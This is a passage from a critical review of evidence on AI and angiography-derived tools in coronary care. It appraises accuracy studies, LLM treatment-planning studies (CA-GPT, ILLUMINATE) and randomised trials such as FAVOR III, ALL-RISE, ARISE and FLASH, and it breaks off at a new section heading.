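The main test of this method, FAST-FFR, appeared in 2019 as *Accuracy of Fractional Flow Reserve Derived From Coronary Angiography*. It included 301 patients and 319 arteries at ten centres in the United States, Europe and Israel. Cardiologists measured FFR with a pressure wire, and an operator who did not know the result ran FFRangio on the films. For detecting an FFR of 0.80 or below, the software had a sensitivity of 93.5% and a specificity of 91.2%.

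Suppose a hospital uses FFRangio on 100 narrowings, 40 of which have an FFR of 0.80 or below when measured by wire. The software correctly classifies 37 of those 40 and 55 of the other 60, making eight errors. If the cardiologist acts on every result, five patients receive a stent that the wire measurement would not have supported, and three go without one that it would have. About one in eight positive results is wrong (5 of 42), as is about one in 19 negative results (3 of 58).

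Those are good results for a method that needs neither a wire nor a drug. Later evidence is broadly consistent with them. The review *From Evidence to Practice* cites a pooled analysis of 700 lesions with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 94%. There are reasons to expect lower accuracy in ordinary use, though. CathWorks, which makes FFRangio, funded the trial, and its staff could exclude cases afterwards, although they did not know the wire result. They rejected 14 arteries for poor data. These exclusions cannot have made a poor method look good, because accuracy would have been 88% rather than 92% even if the software had been wrong about all 14.

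A more serious limit is that FAST-FFR is only partly evidence about AI. *Non-invasive derivation of instantaneous free-wave ratio from invasive coronary angiography*, which describes a newer deep learning model, points out that the earlier studies mostly used three-dimensional reconstruction and fluid mechanics, with a lot of manual input. In FAST-FFR, a skilled person marked the arteries, so a version that finds them by itself could make errors that would not have appeared in the trial.

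Even tests of more automated software often start with a person choosing what to measure. In *Artificial Intelligence-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve in Routine Clinical Practice*, analysts at a core laboratory (a centre that reads images for research) selected narrowings before running a program called AutocathFFR. They chose arteries that were clearly visible in two views with little overlap, and marked the narrowing by hand when necessary. An operator treating a restless patient at night may not have two such views.

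### Why accuracy falls near 0.80

If a narrowing's true ratio is 0.60, measuring it as 0.70 leads to the same advice, but measuring a true ratio of 0.79 as 0.81 reverses it. For a narrowing exactly at the cut-off, the direction of even a tiny error determines the advice, so the software does no better than chance. This is why Kobayashi and colleagues remark that every test has an accuracy of 50% at its own cut-off.

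Based on the errors in FAST-FFR, the FFRangio value should lie between 0.14 below and 0.12 above the wire value in 95% of arteries. If the errors follow a bell curve, a narrowing that measures 0.90 by wire has about a 9% chance of a computed value at or below the 0.80 cutoff, and one that measures 0.82 has about a 44% chance.

The same assumption predicts an accuracy of about 64% for wire values between 0.75 and 0.85. FAST-FFR reported 87%. Kobayashi and colleagues call the result impressive and say that it still needs an explanation. The largest errors may have been in severe narrowings, where they could not change the answer. Few arteries were near the cut-off, so chance may also have contributed.

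For QFR the published figures differ even more. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a study that found an accuracy of 71.3% for ratios between 0.75 and 0.84. *Influence of lesion and disease subsets on the diagnostic performance* reports 91.2% for almost the same range, in 1,077 arteries. A hospital cannot tell from these figures whether its software would be wrong one time in eleven in this range or more than one time in four.

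However, these errors do the least harm, because a narrowing at 0.79 differs little from one at 0.81 and the benefit of treatment doesn't suddenly appear at 0.80. In a stable patient, the cardiologist can pass a pressure wire whenever the computed value is close to the cut-off, and *Influence of lesion and disease subsets* suggests considering this mixed approach. The display discourages this, because a result of 0.79 looks as precise as one of 0.55.

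### Films from a patient having a heart attack

FAST-FFR excluded patients with STEMI and anyone in whom contrast did not flow normally through the artery. About 42% of its patients had unstable angina or a heart attack without ST elevation, and the software was as accurate in them as in stable patients. The trial therefore provides some evidence about urgent cases, but none about the STEMI patients for whom the team is called in at night.

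We can expect trouble in that patient because FFR depends on maximal flow, which depends on the small vessels beyond the narrowing as well as the narrowing itself. During a heart attack, swelling and debris can block some of these vessels, so that even a strong drug cannot open them fully. Less blood then crosses the narrowing, so less pressure is lost there.

In the earlier example, the pressure was 90 mmHg before the narrowing and 68 mmHg beyond it. If the small vessels temporarily allow only 70% of the usual maximal flow, and the pressure loss falls in proportion from 22 to 15 mmHg, a pressure wire would read 75 / 90 = 0.83. Software that assumes normal flow would still report 0.76. The wire reading favours leaving the artery alone and the software's result favours treating it, even though neither involves an error in measuring the narrowing.

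FFRangio is exposed to this problem because it estimates maximal flow from the size of the arteries. It may also misjudge flow outside heart attacks. In FAST-FFR, specificity was 98.7% in the left anterior descending artery but 86.3% in the circumflex and 84.3% in the right coronary. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the software overestimates how much flow can rise in the latter two arteries, which supply less muscle. The pooled analysis of 700 lesions found no significant difference in accuracy between arteries, so this explanation is tentative. QFR should be less exposed because it times the contrast in each patient, but it does so without the drug and must still infer maximal flow.

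Wire readings are a less reliable reference during a heart attack. van der Eijk, Groenland and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of angiography-based FFR in non-culprit vessels of patients presenting with STEMI*, note that temporary changes in the resistance of the small vessels can alter FFR in arteries other than the culprit. In the example above, the wire might read 0.76 a month later, when the small vessels had recovered. The software's original estimate would then have been right about the artery, even though it disagreed with the wire on the night. An accuracy study that treats the wire reading during the heart attack as the truth cannot distinguish this from a real software error.

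The limited data suggest a moderate fall in accuracy. *Influence of lesion and disease subsets* found that QFR agreed with the wire in 96.0% of arteries in patients with angina and 92.4% in patients with an acute heart attack. In the heart attack group, QFR was wrong in 10 of 132 arteries. Nine of those errors were among the 56 arteries with a ratio near the cut-off, where agreement was lowest, at 83.9%. QFR was wrong in only 1 of the other 76, but with so few arteries the true error rates could be quite different.

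A cardiologist has little reason to accept this uncertainty during the emergency, because the decision about a second artery can usually wait if the patient is stable. Randomised trials such as ALL-RISE and FAVOR III test whether patients do as well when cardiologists follow these computed ratios.

### Measuring the artery from inside

OCT shows the artery wall directly, so it avoids the assumptions about flow, but the volume of images makes it difficult to use. Recordings in the test data for Ultreon 3.0, the version of Abbott's software that FDA cleared in April 2026, contained an average of about 280 cross-sections each.

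The software traces the inner edge of the artery in every cross-section and finds the external elastic lamina, a thin layer that marks the vessel's outer boundary. The distance across each outline helps the operator choose the stent's diameter. According to Abbott's *Ultreon™ 3.0 Software* page, the software highlights calcium in orange, measures its arc and thickness, and highlights lipid, or fatty plaque, in blue. Operators prefer to end a stent in healthier wall, so they use the blue areas to choose where it starts and stops. The software also links each cross-section to its position on the angiogram, because the operator uses this X-ray image to place the stent.

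AI does less of the measuring than the marketing suggests. According to the company's summary, published by FDA (2026), the new lipid detection relies on machine learning. Conventional algorithms trace the inner edge of the artery and calculate whether the stent touches the wall, while machine learning checks or prepares their work. One check marks cross-sections in red when the software's confidence in its outline is low.

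The software detected lipid with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 91% in recordings from 108 patients. It correctly highlighted about 2,700 of the 2,790 cross-sections that contained lipid, but also highlighted about 900 of the 10,068 that did not, so about one in four highlighted cross-sections was a false alarm. An operator who avoids every highlighted area might choose a longer stent than necessary, which is less harmful than ending a stent in fatty plaque.

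Abbott compared these results with outlines that human readers had drawn on the same images. Such a test shows that the software reads OCT as trained people do, but it cannot reveal an error that both would make. The summary describes the reference for lipid as outlines of "visible calcific plaque". This is presumably a mistake carried over from another table, but it is unfortunate because the summary is the only published account of the test.

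The link to the angiogram was less accurate. The software correctly located the catheter's marker on 95% of X-ray frames, but it correctly placed only 82% of the positions it had to carry over from one image to the other. Operators can check the match by comparing a branch or the edge of an existing stent in both images, which takes a moment and some attention.

The red warning is a useful safeguard because it alerts the operator to doubtful measurements. It classified 95% of outlines correctly, but 2% were wrong outlines that the software treated as reliable. If the 2% is a share of all cross-sections, an average recording would contain five or six of these errors. They could affect the choice of stent if several occurred in a row at the narrowest point, but would hardly matter if they were scattered singly along the artery.

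Abbott's catheter is intended for arteries between 2.0 and 3.5 millimetres across. It is not intended for the left main artery, one of the places where the US guideline most strongly recommends imaging from inside the artery. None of these tests measured whether operators chose better stents or whether patients did better. Recalls of OCT and FFR software are further evidence of faults that such tests missed.

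### CA-GPT, a language model that plans the stent

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *COMPARE*, tested CA-GPT, a system that turns OCT measurements into a treatment plan. Small image models first trace the artery, classify plaque and estimate FFR from the OCT images. A large language model, built on the open model DeepSeek-R1, then receives these measurements, looks up relevant passages in a library of guidelines and more than 100,000 annotated procedures, and writes a recommendation based on what it finds. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, should make the model less likely to invent facts, and it lets a reader trace the advice to a source.

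Fang and colleagues used records from 96 patients at one hospital in Xi'an, China, to compare CA-GPT's plans with those of ChatGPT-5 and of four junior cardiologists with at most five years' experience. The reference was what senior operators had done, according to the procedure records. Two other experts scored each plan against those records using fixed criteria, and a third settled disagreements.

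| Decision | CA-GPT | ChatGPT-5 | Junior physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to treat the narrowing | 95.8% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Type of device to prepare it | 73.6% | 37.5% | 61.1% |
| Size of that device | 70.8% | 40.3% | 61.1% |
| Stent diameter, within 0.5 mm | 90.3% | 63.9% | 72.2% |
| Stent length, within 5 mm | 80.6% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Whether the stent had expanded enough | 78.4% | 33.0% | 84.1% |
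| Whether the stent lay against the wall | 93.2% | 88.6% | 76.1% |

Of these, the choice of device to prepare the lesion matters most for safety, because the operator may use a plain balloon or something more aggressive, such as a rotating burr. CA-GPT agreed with the reference in 73.6% of cases, ChatGPT-5 in 37.5% and the junior physicians in 61.1%, consistent with 53, 27 and 44 of 72 lesions. The nine-lesion difference between CA-GPT and the junior physicians could easily be chance (P = 0.330). CA-GPT's advantage on stent diameter and length is more convincing. The junior physicians scored slightly higher on stent expansion, but that difference was not significant either.

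Agreement with the operators is a weak standard here. Only 6 of the 96 patients had no PCI, so a program that recommended treatment every time would have agreed with the operators for about 94% of patients, almost as often as CA-GPT did. The tolerance for stent diameter is also wide. A 3.0-millimetre stent counts as a match for a 2.5-millimetre one, although its cross-section is 44% larger.

The scoring may also have been lenient. In the one case the paper shows in detail, CA-GPT offered a choice between a burr and a shock-wave balloon, and suggested stents 27 millimetres long. The operator used a shock-wave balloon and placed two stents, of 38 and 23 millimetres. The paper describes this as perfect agreement on every measure, although the longer stent was 11 millimetres longer than recommended.

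The senior operators may not have made the right decisions either. Stents in the study expanded to an average of 70% of the target, and the study's own criteria treat 80% or less as too little, though some of the measurements may have been taken before a final balloon inflation. A system that matched these operators perfectly would also repeat any mistakes they made. Fang and colleagues did not follow patients for death, heart attack or repeat treatment, and they say that only prospective studies can show whether such agreement leads to better outcomes.

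The comparison with ChatGPT-5 was uneven. CA-GPT analysed the images, while ChatGPT-5 received a list of typed measurements and had to answer in fewer than 40 words. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that translation from Chinese may have introduced errors, and that ChatGPT-5 may follow Western guidelines where the reference followed Chinese ones. The difference in guidelines could explain ChatGPT-5's very low score on stent expansion. Its prompt included the measured expansion, so it may have read the number correctly but applied a different target. The comparison supports a system built for the task over a general chatbot with limited information, but it does not show how the chatbot would perform with the images and the same library.

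Four authors work at the institute that developed CA-GPT, although the paper declares no competing interests. The study's patients were also easier to image than many in an emergency, because it excluded those with too much clot for OCT, those whose arteries the catheter could not enter and those with poor images. About 23% had an acute heart attack. CA-GPT had a clear advantage over junior physicians in planning for patients with acute coronary disease, but not for stable patients. This would be encouraging for urgent work if another hospital found the same. However, most of the acute group had unstable angina, and nobody made a decision under time pressure with the advice on the screen.

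### ILLUMINATE and written advice on difficult cases

A cardiologist can consult a general language model by typing in a case, without any special equipment. *Performance of Large Language Models in Interventional Cardiology* (2025) reports ILLUMINATE, a study of how good this advice is. The investigators wrote up 20 complex cases, ten of coronary disease and ten of structural heart disease, such as faulty valves, and asked each model how it would manage the patient. Five expert cardiologists scored the answers from 0 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy and clinical usefulness, without knowing which model had written them.

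The investigators collected the answers in November and December 2024. They tested GPT-4 on its own, with the relevant European guidelines uploaded, and with internet search. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, the free version of Perplexity and Mistral 7B, a small open model. Newer models have since been released, so the scores do not measure what a cardiologist would get now.

| System | Average score out of 10 | Cases that needed a second prompt for a decision |
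|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with internet search | 7.8 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-4 with guidelines | 7.7 | 4 of 20 |
| Perplexity | 7.0 | 12 of 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.0 | 13 of 20 |
| GPT-4 alone | 6.9 | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.3 | 18 of 20 |

The three forms of GPT-4 make the most useful comparison because they share the same underlying model. Access to guidelines or the internet raised its score by almost a point and made it much more likely to give a definite plan. CA-GPT also relies on access to outside information. In ILLUMINATE, however, someone had already chosen and uploaded the right guideline for each case, which a team would have no time to do during an emergency.

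The study's overall average of 7.1 out of 10 is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. Nine answers scoring 7.7 and one dangerous answer scoring 2 would give the same average. The investigators deliberately did not classify answers as right or wrong, because several treatments can be reasonable for the same patient. That is fair for complex cases, but the study therefore has no count of the answers that would have harmed someone.

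The experts also disagreed about how good the answers were, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that all five gave identical scores. They agreed somewhat more on how the answers ranked, so the ranking of the systems is more trustworthy than the scores. No cardiologists wrote plans for the same cases, and it is quite possible that their plans would have received similar marks.

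The second prompts may matter most for use under pressure. When a system gave a vague answer, the investigators told it to "Take a final decision", and the experts scored the new answer. Some of the vague answers were probably just unhelpful, but in other cases the uncertainty may have been justified, and the prompt replaced it with a firm recommendation. A cardiologist with a deteriorating patient is likely to press for a decision similarly, and would then see an answer that no longer showed how doubtful the case was.

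## Randomised trials of AI-guided care

A randomised trial of AI-guided care measures what happens to patients, whereas most accuracy studies only compare the software's answer with a reference. Investigators randomly assign some patients to doctors who use the software and others to doctors who do not. They count deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures, or measure how long treatment took. The result reflects the combined effects of the software's errors, any corrections by the operator and the treatment that followed. Because it is an average, AI-guided care can look safe overall even if some of the software's advice was harmful.

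Of the trials discussed here, only ARISE, a Taiwanese trial of ECG reading, measured the emergency treatment of STEMI. The trials inside the laboratory mostly enrolled patients whose procedures could have waited, and some of the software they tested did not use AI.

### Faster treatment of STEMI in ARISE

ARISE ran at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei from May 2022 to April 2023 and appeared in NEJM AI in 2024. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council was among its funders. The trial covered 43,234 patients in the emergency department or on the wards who had not had an angiogram in the previous three days. The investigators assigned clusters of patients, rather than individuals, to usual care or to care in which AI software also read the ECG. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by trials.co, doctors in the AI group could see whether the result was positive or negative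 and received a message if it was positive.

Among emergency department patients with a STEMI and a blocked artery, the median time from arrival to the first balloon was 82 minutes with the software and 96 minutes without it (P = 0.002). When the investigators included inpatients and measured from the ECG, the medians were 78.0 and 83.6 minutes, a smaller gain. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023), a summary of the conference presentation, reports times from the ECG to the laboratory of 43.3 minutes with the software and 52.3 minutes without it.

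ARISE's registered primary outcome was the time from ECG to activation for angiography, but its published one was the time from arrival to balloon inflation. Changing the primary outcome can let investigators choose the measure with the largest gain, and the published outcome did show the largest gain. All three measures were better with the software, so it probably did speed up treatment. The size of the gain is less certain, somewhere between 6 and 14 minutes.

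These times come from only 145 patients with a STEMI and a blocked artery, 77 in the AI group and 68 in the control group. The investigators could identify these patients only after an angiogram, so randomisation did not guarantee that the two sets were similar. If the software helped doctors recognise patients with subtle ECGs whom they would otherwise have missed, those patients would count towards the median only in the AI group.

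ARISE also recorded fewer cardiac deaths in the AI group, 85 against 116 (P = 0.029), but faster treatment of STEMI can hardly explain the difference. The US guideline's figure of 7.5% more risk per half-hour of delay implies that treatment 14 minutes sooner would lower a 10% risk of death within a year by about 0.35 percentage points, or one death in roughly 290 patients. The AI group had 77 patients with a blocked artery. Deaths from all causes were slightly more common in the AI group, 1,153 against 1,127, so it must have had more non-cardiac deaths. Chance could explain this pattern, and so could differences in how doctors recorded the cause of death, because the trial was open-label and doctors knew which patients had the AI reading. The American College of Cardiology's summary describes the trial as "blinded", but the published abstract does not.

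The software's alarms were correct 89.5% of the time, which is surprisingly high given that only about one patient in 300 had a blocked artery. The confidence interval, 85.3 to 93.6%, is about as wide as expected from 210 alarms, of which some 190 would have been correct. That is more than the 145 patients whose angiogram showed a blockage, so the investigators presumably counted several ECGs from the same patient or accepted some STEMIs without a blocked artery on the angiogram. Either way, the figure is not comparable with the results for Queen of Hearts.

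A 2026 observational study at a single emergency department also found faster treatment with AI readings (40.0 minutes from arrival to balloon, compared with 47.3). However, specificity was lower, and because the study did not randomise patients, other differences between the groups could explain the time saved.

### Four trials of computed pressure ratios

The four main trials of angiography-derived FFR did not test it in the first hours of a STEMI. They enrolled patients with at least one intermediate narrowing, whose severity is hard to judge by eye, and recorded deaths, heart attacks and repeat treatment over one year.

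FAVOR III China compared QFR with visual judgement in 3,825 patients at 26 centres. In the QFR group, operators treated narrowings with a computed ratio of 0.80 or below. *Virtual Hemodynamic Assessment of Coronary Lesions* describes how patients in both groups wore headphones playing music and waited ten minutes before PCI, so they could not tell whether the calculation was real or a sham. Within a year, 5.8% of the QFR group and 8.8% of the visual-judgement group had an event. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups, was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.83).

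The benefit came mainly from fewer heart attacks and repeat procedures. At five years, event rates were 18% with QFR guidance and 21% without it, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Follow-Up of FAVOR III Suggests QFR-Guided PCI Improves 5-Year Outcomes* (2026). Most of the difference arose in the first two years, and deaths did not differ. A public body, the China National Center for Cardiovascular Diseases, sponsored the trial, according to the registration in trials.co's *The FAVOR III China Study* (2018).

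FAVOR III Europe compared QFR with a pressure wire in 2,000 patients at 34 centres. Aarhus University and Medis, which makes the version of QFR tested, funded the trial. The trial tested whether QFR was non-inferior, meaning that its event rate exceeded the wire's by no more than a margin fixed in advance, here 3.4 percentage points. The event rate was 6.7% with QFR and 4.2% with the wire, a difference of 2.5 points (90% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.2). Because the interval extended above 3.4, the trial did not show that QFR was non-inferior.

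FAVOR III Europe failed to show that QFR was non-inferior, and the QFR group had significantly more events (hazard ratio 1.63, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.41), including nearly twice as many heart attacks (3.7% against 2.0%). Failed non-inferiority trials often leave it unclear whether the new strategy is worse, but here the confidence interval lay entirely above 1. In *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve*, Andersen, Holm and colleagues (2026) found that the excess occurred only in the first year. Between one and two years, 3.2% of each group had an event.

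*Angiography-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve to Guide PCI* (Fearon, Jeremias and colleagues, 2026) reports the ALL-RISE trial, which tested FFRangio in 1,930 patients. Hospitals could compare it with either of two wire measurements, FFR or a resting ratio that needs no drug. The investigators expected 7.5% of patients in each group to have an event and set a non-inferiority margin of 3.5 percentage points (Al Asnag, *ALL-RISE*, 2026). The event rates were 6.9% with FFRangio and 7.1% with the wire, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 2.1 points. *Performance of AI-powered physiologic assessment tool shows promise in ALL-RISE trial* (Cardiovascular News) gives the hazard ratio as 0.98 (0.70 to 1.39). FFRangio was therefore comfortably within the margin, but the margin was generous, since it allowed a rise from 7.5% to almost 11%.

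Procedures in the FFRangio group were also slightly shorter, with a median of 39 minutes versus 42. The American College of Cardiology's *ALL-RISE* (2026) lists the sponsor's role in choosing and monitoring the hospitals among the trial's limitations.

The FAST III trial compared a third product, vessel FFR, with wire FFR at 37 European sites. *Angiography-Based Physiology to Guide Coronary Revascularization* (2026), by Daemen, van der Eijk and colleagues, reports an event rate of 7.5% in both groups. The software calculates the ratio from a three-dimensional measurement of the artery, and the paper's abstract does not mention AI. Pie Medical Imaging, which makes the software, and Siemens Healthineers funded the trial.

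| Trial | Patients | Comparator | Events at one year, software v comparator | Difference in percentage points | Margin | Acute cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVOR III China (QFR) | 3,825 | Visual judgement | 5.8% v 8.8% | −3.0 | None; tested for superiority | 58% unstable angina, 5% heart attack at least 72 hours earlier |
| FAVOR III Europe (QFR) | 2,000 | Wire FFR | 6.7% v 4.2% | +2.5 (90% interval 0.9 to 4.2) | 3.4 | About a third, after stabilisation |
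| ALL-RISE (FFRangio) | 1,930 | Wire FFR or resting ratio | 6.9% v 7.1% | −0.2 (upper limit 2.1) | 3.5 | Under 10% |
| FAST III (vessel FFR) | 2,211 analysed | Wire FFR | 7.5% v 7.5% | −0.02 (95% interval −2.25 to 2.21) | 3.0 | 18.7% |

### Why the verdicts differ

The comparator explains much of the contrast between China and Europe, because visual judgement is a fairly weak standard. According to SCAI, the US society for interventional cardiologists, it missed flow-limiting narrowings in 31% of the patients in FAVOR III China. It also led operators to plan unnecessary treatment. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* reports that QFR changed the plan for 23.3% of patients, and that 19.6% avoided treatment of at least one artery. TCTMD's *FAVOR III China* (2022) adds that events fell most where the plan had changed, as expected if the advice was responsible.

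The same kind of software led to more treatment than a pressure wire did. In FAVOR III Europe, 54.4% of the QFR group and 45.8% of the wire group had a study narrowing treated, and operators implanted 823 and 650 stents respectively. In ALL-RISE, operators treated 44.3% of narrowings assessed with FFRangio and 35.4% of those assessed with the wire. In FAVOR III China, by contrast, computed ratios led to less treatment than visual judgement. Computed ratios could be better than visual judgement and still worse than the wire, so the results of the two FAVOR trials are compatible.

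Operators using FFRangio in ALL-RISE treated more narrowings than the accuracy studies would predict. If about 35 in 100 narrowings really qualified for treatment, as in the wire group, FFRangio would flag about 39 in 100 at the sensitivity and specificity found in FAST-FFR, but operators treated 44. A false-positive rate about twice that in FAST-FFR would account for the difference. This comparison is rough because some hospitals used the resting ratio and operators may not have followed every result. Al Asnag suggests that many of the extra treatments involved values near the cut-off, where treating and waiting have given similar outcomes in earlier trials.

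Stents can clot or narrow again, but placing more of them does not always worsen outcomes. In ALL-RISE, the FFRangio group had more treatment but no more events. Extra stents also do not easily explain the result of FAVOR III Europe, in which the QFR group had 17 more heart attacks than the wire group (37 against 20) and received 173 more stents. If the extra stents had caused all the additional heart attacks, about one in ten of those stents would have led to a heart attack within a year. The hospitals recorded only three more procedure-related heart attacks with QFR than with the wire. Some of the excess may therefore have come from narrowings that went untreated because of a wrong QFR result, or from chance.

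The choice of endpoint can hide overtreatment. ALL-RISE counted unplanned repeat treatment but not an unnecessary stent placed on the first day. Software that recommends too many stents may do slightly better on this part of the endpoint, because it leaves fewer narrowings that could need unplanned treatment later. The risks of a stent last beyond the year the trial reported. The American College of Cardiology raises the possibility of overtreatment for this reason, despite similar outcomes at one year.

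The wire group in FAVOR III Europe also did unusually well. Its event rate was 4.2%, compared with 7.1% in the ALL-RISE wire group and 7.5% in the FAST III wire group, while rates in the three software groups ranged only from 6.7% to 7.5%. The trials enrolled different patients and defined repeat treatment differently, so this comparison does not overturn the European result, but chance may have exaggerated it. A simple test of the difference between the hazard ratios of FAVOR III Europe and ALL-RISE gives a P value of about 0.05, so it is not certain that the two trials disagree.

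The products also differ. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* notes that even the two FAVOR trials used QFR programs from different companies, AngioPlus in China and QAngio XA 3D in Europe. In the European trial, QFR classified 37.2% of narrowings in the circumflex and its branches as flow-limiting, compared with 15.4% by wire, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Functional Diagnostic Accuracy of Quantitative Flow Ratio in Online Assessment of Coronary* (2024). A gap this large suggests a systematic error in that artery.

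The operator also affects the result. Al Asnag cites a substudy of FAVOR III Europe in which QFR values differed considerably between the hospitals and the core laboratory, and suggests that manual adjustments may have contributed. The trial finished enrolling in 2023, before the FDA cleared the version of QFR that automates more of those steps, so it cannot show whether the added automation reduces these differences.

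For a stable patient in a hospital with pressure wires, FAVOR III Europe is a good reason not to rely on the version of QFR it tested, while ALL-RISE and FAST III give reasonable support for using FFRangio or vessel FFR instead of a wire. FAVOR III China supports using QFR if the operator would otherwise judge by eye, as many do.

### FLASH and the size of the stent

FLASH is the main trial of AI that measures arteries for a stent. It was reported in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Fully Automated Quantitative Coronary Angiography vs Optical Coherence Tomography–Guided PCI* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) and randomised 400 patients at 13 South Korean centres. Software called MPXA-2000 measured the artery automatically from the angiogram in one group, while operators measured it from inside with OCT in the other. About 40% of the patients had acute coronary disease, including 14% with a heart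 attack. Medipixel, which makes the software, and a public fund for medical devices paid for the trial. Four of the authors had received consulting fees from Medipixel.

The primary endpoint, the smallest cross-sectional area inside the stent at the end of the procedure, averaged 6.3 square millimetres with the software and 6.2 with OCT. The software was non-inferior because, based on the confidence interval, its average was at most 0.28 square millimetres smaller than OCT's, which was within the margin of 0.8.

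Stent area is a surrogate, measured in place of what happens to the patient. A small area makes later narrowing and clotting more likely, and investigators can measure it in every patient on the day of the procedure. Deaths and heart attacks are too rare to compare in a trial of this size. After six months, there had been one death and two repeat procedures among the 398 patients in FLASH. If 5% of patients had an event in a year, a trial would need about 3,700 patients for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of two percentage points.

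The surrogate does not measure other faults. On the final OCT images, 13.6% of patients in the software group had a stent that did not lie fully against the artery wall, compared with 5.6% in the OCT group. Kim and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because the stents were wide at those points and earlier studies found no clear link with later events. About half of the patients in each group had an underexpanded stent by the trial's definition, so OCT guidance did not ensure adequate expansion either.

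Operators in the software group saw the OCT images after they considered the procedure finished, and they treated 33 of the 200 patients (16.5%) further, mostly with another high-pressure balloon to expand the stent. The investigators measured the primary endpoint before these corrections, but the six-month results include any effect the corrections had. A hospital that buys the software because it has no OCT could not make these corrections.

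The AI's contribution is also uncertain. The protocol called for a stent about 20% wider than the artery beyond the narrowing and strongly recommended a high-pressure balloon afterwards. Those instructions might have produced good stent areas with manual measurements too. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* argues that manual measurement or visual judgement would have been the right comparator. Kim and colleagues concede that the margin looks large compared with the difference between OCT and ordinary angiographic guidance in a recent trial. Ordinary guidance might therefore also have fallen within the margin.

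### Patients in the middle of a heart attack

The label "acute" in these trials covers patients in very different conditions. FAVOR III China excluded anyone who had a heart attack in the previous 72 hours, and most of its acute patients had unstable angina without a rise in troponin. FAVOR III Europe excluded patients within 24 hours of a STEMI and those in cardiogenic shock. It included patients who, after the emergency was over and the culprit artery had been treated, came back for assessment of another narrowing.

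ALL-RISE had fewer than 100 acute patients in each group. If they had events at the same rate as the other patients, each group would have had about seven, far too few to tell whether FFRangio was safe for acute patients. Ajay Kirtane, the trial's senior author, told touchCARDIO that FFRangio needs further validation for non-culprit narrowings in patients with an acute heart attack. AIR-STEMI, a trial in STEMI patients with disease in several arteries, should provide more direct evidence.

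*From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* concludes that no trial has shown that AI-guided care of acute coronary disease reduces death, further heart attacks or repeat treatment. The closest to an exception is a planned secondary analysis of FAVOR III China, *Two-year outcomes of quantitative flow ratio-based physiology-guided percutaneous coronary intervention in patients*, which covered 2,371 low-risk acute patients, 93.7% of whom had unstable angina. By one year, 6.1% of the group guided by quantitative flow ratio (QFR) and 8.2% of the visually guided group had had an event, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.055). By two years, the rates were 8.3% and 11.7% (P = 0.009). These results are encouraging for patients who come to hospital urgently but are stable during the procedure, but they do not apply to patients with a blocked artery and falling blood pressure.

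### When the software was wrong

The protocols in the trials of computed ratios required operators to follow the computed value. ALL-RISE called for immediate treatment if FFRangio was 0.80 or below and no treatment if it was higher. FAVOR III Europe also required treatment at or below the cut-off. An operator who distrusted a value of 0.77 because the film was poor, and so left the artery untreated, would have departed from the protocol, even though the same decision might have been good judgement in ordinary practice.

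A similar event rate in both groups does not show how operators handled the wrong values. Suppose that each patient has one narrowing and that the software misclassifies eight narrowings in 100, as in the earlier example based on FAST-FFR. Suppose also that following a wrong value raises a patient's risk of an event within a year by ten percentage points. If operators follow all eight wrong values, the group's event rate rises by 0.8 points. If they catch half of the errors, it rises by 0.4 points. ALL-RISE could not exclude an increase of up to 2.1 points, so its result is compatible with operators catching all, some or none of the errors.

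Investigators would need more information to distinguish these possibilities. They could ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the software's value, then record whether they changed their minds. They would also need a wire reading that the operator did not see, to tell which advice was wrong. The strategy trials had no reason to collect such readings in the software group, because they were testing whether patients could do without the wire.

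ARISE has a similar limitation, because its median times combine patients whose STEMI the software detected with any it missed. A doctor who saw a negative result may have examined the tracing as carefully as before or moved on to the next patient. Even a long delay for a few patients would barely change the median for all 77.

ALL-RISE began because operators doubted whether they could trust the software, according to an interview published by HMP Global Learning Network. The trial is good evidence that a hospital can adopt FFRangio for patients like those it enrolled. It is much less useful to an operator faced with a particular value that looks wrong, and a favourable trial result may make some operators less inclined to question such a value.

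### Asking colleagues instead

An operator who is unsure can also ask other people. *Real-Time Heart Team for Revascularization in Complex Coronary Artery Disease* (2026) reports EHEART, a trial of online consultation during angiography. It included 490 patients at three centres, all with disease in the left main artery or in all three main arteries. For these patients, a group of specialists called a heart team usually meets after the angiogram to choose between PCI, bypass surgery and drugs. Half of the patients had this conventional meeting, and for the other half the specialists met online while the patient was still on the table.

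The online discussions lasted an average of 4.0 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes for the face-to-face meetings. Patients in the online group waited a median of two days for their final treatment, compared with five in the conventional group, and 12.5% needed a second catheterisation, compared with 98.9%. After a year, 8.2% of the online group and 10.6% of the conventional group had died or had a heart attack, a stroke, unplanned repeat treatment or readmission for angina. The difference was −2.45 percentage points (95% confidence interval −7.61 to 2.71), and the online approach was reported as non-inferior. The interval is wide because only about 46 patients had an event.

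The two groups received PCI, surgery and drugs in similar proportions, so the faster discussions did not noticeably change the overall pattern of treatment. Specialists and patients rarely made the decision together at the same time in either group, but they did so less often in online cases (2.0%) than in conventional ones (11.5%).

Unlike the measuring software, colleagues can ask about the patient's frailty or kidney function, notice that a film is poor and suggest waiting. They can also be wrong, and a junior operator may defer to a senior colleague as readily as to the software's measurement. EHEART did not test whether this happens, nor did it compare colleagues with software. Its patients could safely wait days for treatment, so the trial does not show whether the approach would work in an emergency. Four minutes is short enough for a decision about a second artery once flow has returned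 to the first, but too long when blood pressure is collapsing. At night, the hospital would also need a surgeon and a second cardiologist awake and able to see the films.

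## Experiments in which clinicians receive right and wrong advice

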